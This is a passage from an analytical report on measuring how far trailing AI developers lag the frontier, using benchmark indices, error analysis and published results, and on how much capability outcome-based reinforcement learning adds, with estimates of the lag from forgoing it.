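Epoch AI's paired comparison removes the shared movement, because it compares Kimi K2.6 with a past record-holder, such as Gemini 3 Pro, within the same refit. The general formula for the variance of a difference is

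Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the last term is large when the two scores rise and fall together. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 3.3 points for Kimi K2.6 and 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. If these errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, or 3.7 months. With a correlation of 0.9, which is an assumption, it would be 1.5 points, or 1.2 months.

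In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, where the two anchor models have no uncertainty, Kimi K2.6's interval runs only from 149.37 to 152.57. At 14 points a year, that width equals 2.7 months of progress. Because the frontier advances in jumps, the actual range of lags is a little wider, from 5.0 to 8.4 months.

The rule works almost exactly for Kimi K3. Its score in the same data is 157.33, which a closed model first reached 4.4 months before Kimi K3 was announced. The interval around that score is 5.0 points wide, which the rule converts to 4.3 months. Looking up when closed models first reached each end of the interval gives lags of 2.8 and 7.1 months, which are also about 4.3 months apart. So a lag of "about four months" for one recent model can easily be wrong by two months in either direction. The interval doesn't include errors from badly chosen tests or from practice on public questions.

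### Do harder tests repair the damage?

Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to Ho and colleagues, so evaluators keep replacing them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how short the relief can be. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

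If the odds of success rose steadily over those 14 months, frontier scores were between 20% and 80% for fewer than six of them, and the test was most informative in that range. It was also uninformative before then, when scores were near zero, because p(1 − p) approaches zero as p does. A score of 5% on the original 50 problems is two or three correct answers, and one lucky answer raises it by 2 percentage points.

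The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 5% and the 97.6% are therefore scores on different sets of problems, and the highest achievable score on the old set may have been well below 100%. To estimate the lag of a trailing model that solves half of the corrected problems, an evaluator needs scores on the same 43 problems for the closed models of a year earlier, but developers may have withdrawn some of those models.

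Saturation at the frontier does little harm to a backward-looking lag, provided those older scores exist. The evaluator compares the trailing model with the frontier of some months ago, and both can be in the middle of the range even when today's best model is at the top. Saturation distorts the present score gap first, because a better frontier model can no longer score higher. The lag becomes unreliable only when the trailing model also nears the maximum.

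Keeping benchmark questions secret may not delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues say their results challenge the common assumption that it does. Secrecy can prevent developers from training models on the test questions, but models can still get better at that kind of problem.

A composite scale reduces the problem by combining old and new tests. For example, CAISI's July fit includes results from older tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, that its main table doesn't list. But every link between old and new tests adds some error, and the newest tests have useful scores for the fewest models.

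New tests can also be more sensitive to the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% the same day with software that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize (2026) reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and treats the first as the like-for-like figure. If a trailing developer's model scored 65% a year later, it would be at most 12 months behind by the first score, but it would not yet have caught up by the second. An evaluator has to run both models with equivalent software, which is hard to define when one developer has built features into its own service.

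METR's time horizon has no percentage maximum, but it also saturates. If a model still solves most of the longest tasks, the length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia puts the longest horizon, from April 2026, at roughly 17 hours. A trailing model with a horizon of five hours can still be dated in the usual way, but two models above 16 hours cannot be ranked with any confidence.

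### When a lag can only be bounded

Where a test cannot locate the trailing model, it may still limit how far behind that model can be:

| Trailing model's result | What the test shows about its lag |
|---|---|
| In the middle of the range, with older frontier models tested | An estimate, with an error that follows from the rule above |
| Near the maximum | At most the time since the frontier first got near the maximum |
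| Near zero | At least the time since the frontier first scored clearly above zero |
| Below every frontier model tested | At least the time since the release of the oldest one |

A perfect score is weak evidence of parity, as the second row shows. If closed models saturated a test a year ago and an open-weight model does so today, the open-weight model's lag could be anything from zero to 12 months. The third row applies only when the margin is clear. A model that solved none of the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems could still be as good as the frontier of July 2025, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would have an 11% chance of solving none.

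Bounds from several tests can be combined if the tests measure the same ability. If one test puts the lag at no more than nine months and another puts it at no less than four, the combined estimate is four to nine months. Turning each bound into a best guess and averaging the guesses would give a precise figure that neither test supports.

### The acceleration of the ECI

The error rule requires the frontier's rate of progress, and that rate seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores, joined at a break date τ:

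score = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope rose from 8.3 ECI points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them with two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI drew new sets of records at random from the original 17, the bent line did better in 90% of the sets on the first measure and about 80% on the second.

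That is fairly good evidence that progress accelerated, but the size and date of the acceleration are much less certain. The 90% interval for its size is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-3.5's interval, for instance, runs from 104 to 122, because few of the benchmarks in the index have results for it.

The analysis didn't test whether a smooth curve fits better than a sudden bend. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 with eight kinds of curve, including quadratic and exponential ones. It fitted each curve to data up to a cutoff date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then repeated this with later cutoff dates. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Several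 smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. The same lag in months may therefore represent more progress in those fields than in others.

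Progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis estimates that reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, gained 14 ECI points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's faster trend seems to begin around February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning. The ECI has a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's September data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. The average of 6 points a year hides this change in speed.

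Some of the acceleration could come from the measurements. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models they are meant to measure, so the ECI and METR's horizon may share an error instead of confirming each other. Saturation could cause such an error if the newest tests look harder than they are, as Ho and colleagues suspect. The latest models would then get too much credit for their scores, which would exaggerate the gaps at the top of the scale. Another reason for caution is that METR estimated much faster recent progress after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*.

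These doubts matter less for a lag measured in 2026, because the recent rate is about 14 to 16 points a year in Epoch AI's analyses, whatever the rate was before 2024. With the published 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to 5.3 to 7.4 months. At the earlier rate, with an interval of 6 to 11 points a year, the same gap would correspond to 9 to 16 months. Comparisons between a lag in 2023 and one in 2026 are therefore much less reliable than either set of scores suggests.

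If the lag reaches back past the break, dividing the whole gap by either rate alone gives the wrong answer. For example, a developer 12 points behind on 8 October 2024, six months after Epoch AI's break date, would have a lag of 12.2 months. The frontier gained 7.7 of those points in the six months since the break, and would have taken 6.2 months to gain the other 4.3 at the old rate. Dividing all 12 points by the new rate gives 9.3 months, and dividing them by the old rate gives 17.3.

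### A steady lag and a growing gap

If a developer stays six months behind the frontier, its score gap is half of the frontier's yearly gain. Using Epoch AI's two slopes, that gap would be 4.2 points before April 2024 and 7.7 after it. A chart of the lag would be flat even though the developer's capability gap had almost doubled.

Real open-weight models show how loosely the two measures are connected. These figures all come from Epoch AI's September data, with the lag counted from the first closed model to score as high:

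| Open-weight model | Release or announcement | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 months | 3.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 3.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

DeepSeek-V2 and R1 trailed the frontier by the same number of points, but V2's lag in months was more than 12 times as long because the frontier had barely moved in the year before V2's release. Open-weight developers were much closer to the frontier in months with Kimi K2.6 than with V2, but two and a half times as far behind in points.

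### Months compared with other units

The same six-month lag can be expressed in several units. The table uses Epoch AI's two slopes, the slope of the ARC-AGI benchmark from its methodology, and the growth rates for METR's horizon in *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, which are about 3 times a year before 2024 and 10 times a year recently:

| Meaning of a six-month lag | At the earlier pace | At the recent pace |
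|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Frontier's odds on an ARC-AGI puzzle, relative to the trailing model's | 2.4 times | 5.1 times |
| Frontier's time horizon, relative to the trailing model's | 1.7 times (0.8 doublings) | 3.2 times (1.7 doublings) |

A gap measured in score points depends on the assumptions behind the scale, though not on the frontier's speed. The ECI is meant to be linear, but Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI points. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

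Odds have a concrete meaning, since they show how much more likely the frontier model is to solve a given task, but they differ from test to test. A gap of 7.7 ECI points multiplies the odds by 5.1 on ARC-AGI but only by 1.9 on WeirdML, which mixes easy and hard tasks. The same essay also objects to treating equal steps in odds as equal steps in ability. If someone's chance of beating you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the odds multiply by the same factor each time, but the person may not have gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

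Lag is easier to picture when measured in doublings of the time horizon. At the recent pace, a developer six months behind has a model that handles one-hour tasks about as well as the frontier model handles three-hour tasks. But this measure is based mostly on software work and is unavailable for frontier models with time horizons above 16 hours.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can be a badly misleading measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the frontier's compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year up to May 2024, or 2.0 to 2.2 every six months. At that rate, 11-fold growth would take 18 to 21 months. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, suggest that GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5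 and scored only 1.8 ECI points lower.

Months are the natural unit for questions about time, such as how long defenders have before a capability spreads, but the score gap or the odds better describe what a trailing model cannot do today. A developer deciding whether to give up a training method has to start with the score gap, because the method adds capability, and the lag from losing that capability depends on how fast other developers are advancing. A loss of 8 ECI points would have put the developer 11.5 months behind at the pace before April 2024, and 6.2 months behind at the pace since.

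## How much capability does outcome-based RL add?

The ideal experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model with outcome-based RL and another with the best available imitative training, then compare them. DeepSeek came fairly close while developing R1, when it trained several models from the same base, V3-Base, and published their scores. Some later models have had far more RL, so DeepSeek's results probably understate what RL adds at the frontier today.

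### DeepSeek's before-and-after results

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base with RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for a correct result and an equally weighted reward for format, which the model earned by putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

During training, DeepSeek tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a contest for strong American high-school students. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the final model scored 86.7%. On MATH, a collection of problems graded by difficulty, success on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. This training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had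 spent on pretraining.

Some of the 62-point rise on AIME probably doesn't come from better mathematical ability. A base model has only learned to continue text, and it often rambles or fails to give its answer in the required form. Imitative training can correct that without RL.

To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of long reasoning and then applied outcome-based RL. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0% on AIME, and RL raised this to 74.0%, a gain of 15 points. But DeepSeek trained its later models using reasoning that R1-Zero had learned, so the fine-tuning examples probably already contained some of the benefit of RL. The 15 points are therefore likely to understate what RL added, and the 62 points overstate it.

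DeepSeek also compared R1 with V3, the ordinary chat model it had built on the same base. The last column below compares their odds of success:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | R1's odds relative to V3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 6.1 times |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 3.4 times |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 1.7 times |
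| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% | 1.7 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 1.3 times |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 1.3 times |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 0.8 times |

The mathematics gain doesn't seem to come from memorised problems. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had trained the models, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3.

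DeepSeek's post-training of V3, however, included RL as well as supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* adds that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 is therefore closer to a version (c) developer's model than to a version (a) developer's, and the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect of RL. But R1 also benefited from fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including some 178,000 on general subjects, so not every gain in the table is due to RL.

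### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has some ability to solve it, although someone who asks only once will usually get a wrong answer. RL might simply make such rare successes common. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

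Take an invented test with two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. RL raises A to 80% but lowers B to zero. The average scores are:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

RL made the model more than six times as likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when given 100 attempts.

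Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
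| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes models find correct solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach them fundamentally new reasoning.

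A model can guess a numerical answer if it gets hundreds of tries, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one properly reasoned solution. The sample is small, but guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

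Those experiments used less RL than some later ones. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training with a recipe called ProRL increased the range of problems a model could solve. ProRL ran for roughly 2,000 steps, judging by the comparison in Khatri and colleagues. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that both results can be right. They trained two models on mathematics and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. RL usually raised the success rate on one attempt and lowered it within 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The gains with many attempts tended to appear where the base model solved few problems.

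Cheng and colleagues also compared how models solved 240 questions before and after RL, using 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's used a much faster search.

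This doesn't prove that the faster search was new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model picks each existing strategy can by itself raise or lower its success over a fixed number of attempts. If RL makes a useful but very rare strategy more common, the model will solve problems that the base model failed 1,024 times.

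Later work in 2026 has not settled the matter:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on the larger Qwen3-14B raised success on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points and lowered it on 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained from the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, its best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new capabilities, but sixteen attempts are too few to show it. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake.
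- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around the problem that RL learns nothing when every attempt fails. A teacher gives guidance on a few problems just beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. This improved success on 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary RL did. Part of the credit belongs to the teacher, however.

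Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if the base model could never show it, however many attempts it had. Read literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a model that can choose any token at each position will eventually write any given solution by chance, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Any practical test has to stop after some number of attempts, and the result may depend on that number.

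The dispute has limited bearing on a developer's lag, because most users ask once and can't check 256 answers to find the right one, and benchmark scores usually reflect single attempts. A rise from 10% to 28% helps those users equally whether RL created the ability or drew it out. The distinction matters to a developer that has given up RL, because other methods, such as sampling many answers and checking them, might bring out ability the model already has.

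On long tasks, the distinction is even less useful. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the task on 0.08% of attempts and would probably fail all of 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task on 36% of attempts. The agent can now do a task that was practically out of reach, without having learned to do any new step.

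### More RL compute, smaller gains

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, studied how performance grows with the compute spent on RL. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before RL and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the second half. The test problems were 1,000 mathematics questions held out from the training set.

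Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. To see what such a curve implies, take a starting score of 25%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, all invented:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43.0% | – |
| 20,000 | 49.0% | 6.0 points |
| 40,000 | 53.8% | 4.8 points |
| 80,000 | 57.0% | 3.2 points |
| 160,000 | 58.9% | 1.9 points |

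The ceiling applies only to a fixed model, training set and recipe. For instance, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model also raised it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. RL therefore seems to add more to a better base model, although it is hard to separate the benefit of RL from that of the base in such a comparison.

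Experiments with weaker recipes may also understate what a leading developer gets from RL. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms and found only slight differences between them. With every algorithm, the RL-trained model's success rate on one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. RL could therefore add much more, even if it only draws out abilities the base model already has.

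How much more is in dispute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that RL scales surprisingly badly and that most of its benefit comes from enabling models to use longer reasoning productively. From OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models, Ord estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much RL compute to get the gain that 100 times as much reasoning at run time would give. He then extends the comparison to pretraining:

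1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last.
2. Other researchers estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in compute at run time.
3. RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time reasoning does, so a comparable step would need about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

Ord calls the final number an educated guess. He explains it partly by how little information RL extracts from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. In outcome-based RL, a correct-or-incorrect reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt may be thousands of tokens long. R1, for example, used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem in one set of mathematics contests. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*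 (2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording, whereas the single bit from RL shows whether the model's own reasoning worked.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls Ord's framing useful but points out that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast. The first objection seems stronger, because the extreme ratio of 10,000 to 100 depends on a few curves from a single developer. OpenAI also acted as if further post-training was a good investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

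Even if Ord is right, a developer would still lose significant capability by giving up RL altogether. His argument concerns the next increase in RL compute, and he accepts that the early increases brought impressive gains because developers started from very little. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, and report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A developer without outcome-based RL would miss all of those early gains, though its disadvantage would grow more slowly from here if returns are now falling as Ord expects.

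### The gain expressed as pretraining compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many times as much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. This multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

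On GPQA Diamond, o1 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across two model families and three science and mathematics benchmarks, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. At least on those benchmarks, reasoning training helped roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute used.

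The size of the gain depends on how long the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI could estimate how much of the gain came from longer reasoning. About half did, and the other half remained with extended thinking off. If the two effects multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.

A developer without RL could lose more than the first half of that split, because longer reasoning helps only a model that can use it, for instance by noticing a mistake and going back. When DeepSeek took the majority answer from 64 attempts by GPT-4o, the model's AIME 2024 score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Length also affects the results without extended thinking, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens in that mode as its predecessor did.

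Switching off a model's reasoning also doesn't undo its RL training. The weights are the same in both modes, so comparing the modes measures the value of longer reasoning but leaves out whatever RL taught the model to do in short answers. The same problem affects any comparison with a model that a developer sells as "non-reasoning" but has trained with outcome-based RL.

The estimates have errors in both directions. Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that GPT-4o was the base for o1. If Anthropic or OpenAI also improved the data between models, the estimates overstate the gain from RL. But later models in a family usually benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes compute look more effective than it is and the estimated gain from RL too low. The central figure of 10 also applies mainly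 to the first reasoning models, which came before developers sharply increased RL compute. For a developer deciding in 2026 whether to forgo outcome-based RL, it could be several times too high or too low.

### Which skills gain most?

Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. The gains were large in mathematics and very small in creative writing and on GeoBench, the test of locating photographs. This roughly fits the idea that RL helps most where software can check the answer. But the benchmarks are mostly tasks with checkable answers, so they may exaggerate how widely the benefit extends.

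DeepSeek's stages show more directly which rewards improved which skills. The first RL stage of R1 used outcome-based rewards, plus a small reward for reasoning in one language. The second stage added preference-based rewards towards its end:

| Benchmark | Before and after the first RL stage | Before and after the second RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
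| SWE-Bench Verified | 39.6% → 44.6% | 45.6% → 49.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1% → 83.8% | 83.1% → 84.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% → 28.2% | 24.9% → 30.1% |
| IFEval | 71.7% → 72.0% | 78.1% → 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (writing and conversation) | 50.1% → 55.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0% → 73.2% | 75.6% → 92.3% |

Outcome-based RL did little to improve conversation. The large gains in conversation came in the second stage, and *DeepSeek-R1* links them to general instruction data and preference rewards. A version (b) developer could still use both, so it should lose little in everyday conversation and writing.

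The rise on SimpleQA is more surprising, because rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems doesn't teach a model obscure facts. R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning, also improved, scoring 30.3% compared with V3-Base's 20.1%. The most likely explanation is that reasoning at length helps the model recall what it learned in pretraining. If so, a developer without outcome-based RL would also score lower on knowledge tests, though the loss would be much smaller than in mathematics.

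Training on one subject doesn't reliably help with others. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Imitation was even less reliable. After fine-tuning on mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model, the Gemma model did worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. These results favour the "contingent" world, in which developers have to train skills separately. In that world, how much a developer loses by giving up outcome-based RL depends on how many fields its competitors have applied it to.

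RL's effect is hardest to assess on long agent tasks. R1's odds of fixing a software fault were only 1.3 times V3's, but DeepSeek says it had not applied RL extensively to software engineering because the tests take so long to run that they slow training. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that RL adds little to such work. *KARL* found a large gain from training directly on agent tasks, with one attempt by the trained model about as effective as eight by the base model. Developers have since prioritized agentic coding, and they usually change the base model, the data and the amount of RL together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's tests, against R1's 49%, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much of the improvement came from RL.

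## How many months of lag would forgoing outcome-based RL imply?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how far a developer would fall behind by forgoing outcome-based RL. The closest published figure is Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain of about ten, which measures compute rather than time. The three calculations below are therefore new, though they use published scores and growth rates. They suggest that in autumn 2026 a developer of version (b), which still trains on human preferences, would be roughly 5 to 17 months behind. The range is wide mostly because it is unknown whether the advantage from RL has kept growing since 2025.

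All three calculations assume that the developer matches its competitors in everything else, including compute, staff and data.

### Why the open-weight lag is a poor proxy

Evaluators have measured the lag of open-weight models, but that lag is a poor estimate of the lag from forgoing outcome-based RL because open-weight developers trail for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the main reason is that they have less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers with little compute can copy the leaders' methods and distill their models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

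These developers also need outcome-based RL themselves. Epoch AI cites Lambert's point that a model usually learns to reason in many environments through large-scale trial and error, not from a stronger model's outputs alone.

A developer of version (a) or (b) would be in the opposite position, with plenty of compute but no outcome-based RL or distillation. If RL were twice as valuable as people think and benefited open-weight and closed developers equally, the open-weight lag would stay the same.

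### Matched models

The most direct method compares two models that one developer released at about the same time, only one of which had reasoning training. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and o3 on 16 April. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GPT-4.1 has an ECI of 137.60 and o3, which set a new record, has 147.27. Suppose that GPT-4.1 was the best OpenAI could have offered without outcome-based RL. The frontier had first passed 137.60 when o1 came out on 17 December 2024, so OpenAI would have been 3.9 months behind. Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives a much longer lag:

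9.67 / 15 × 12 = 7.7 months.

The two answers differ because o1 raised the record from 136.68 to 142.83 in one day, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.9 points above the old record, which o1-mini held. If it had scored one point lower, the lag would have been 7.1 months, counted from o1-mini's release in September. GPT-4.1 does score below o1-mini in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, with 136.19 against o1-mini's 136.75 at high effort, so the lag is 3.9 or 7.1 months depending on the edition of the index.

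The May 2026 table allows two other comparisons. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model. On the day R1 came out, V3's score was 4.3 months behind the frontier and R1's was 1.1 months behind, a difference of 3.2 months. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, was 2.4 months behind o1.

| Comparison | Edition of the ECI | Score gap | Lag by date | Lag by division |
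|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | May 2026 | 9.7 points | 3.9 months | 7.7 months |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | October 2025 | 8.0 points | 7.1 months | 6.4 months |
| V3 and R1 | May 2026 | 6.7 points | 3.2 months | 5.4 months |
| GPT-4.5 and o1 | May 2026 | 5.1 points | 2.4 months | 4.1 months |

The method depends on these assumptions:

- The weaker model had no outcome-based RL. This is doubtful for GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI describes as optimised for coding, a field where tests make convenient rewards. It is also doubtful for V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from an early version of R1. Any hidden RL makes the measured lag too short.
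- The stronger model differs only in its reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1, but it also considers the older GPT-4o plausible. If o3 had better data or a better base, the measured lag is too long. GPT-4.5 and o1 are a poor match in the other direction, because OpenAI used about 18 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4.
- The ECI gives a fair picture of the work that matters. Its benchmarks are mostly tasks with checkable answers, where RL helps most.

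The dates of these models are a bigger problem than any of the assumptions. When o3 came out in April 2025, reasoning models had been public for only seven months, so developers using outcome-based RL had had little time to build a lead. However valuable RL was, a comparison from that month could hardly have shown a lag much longer than seven months. By September 2026 those developers had had 24 months, but there seems to be no leading model from 2026 that is plausibly free of outcome-based RL.

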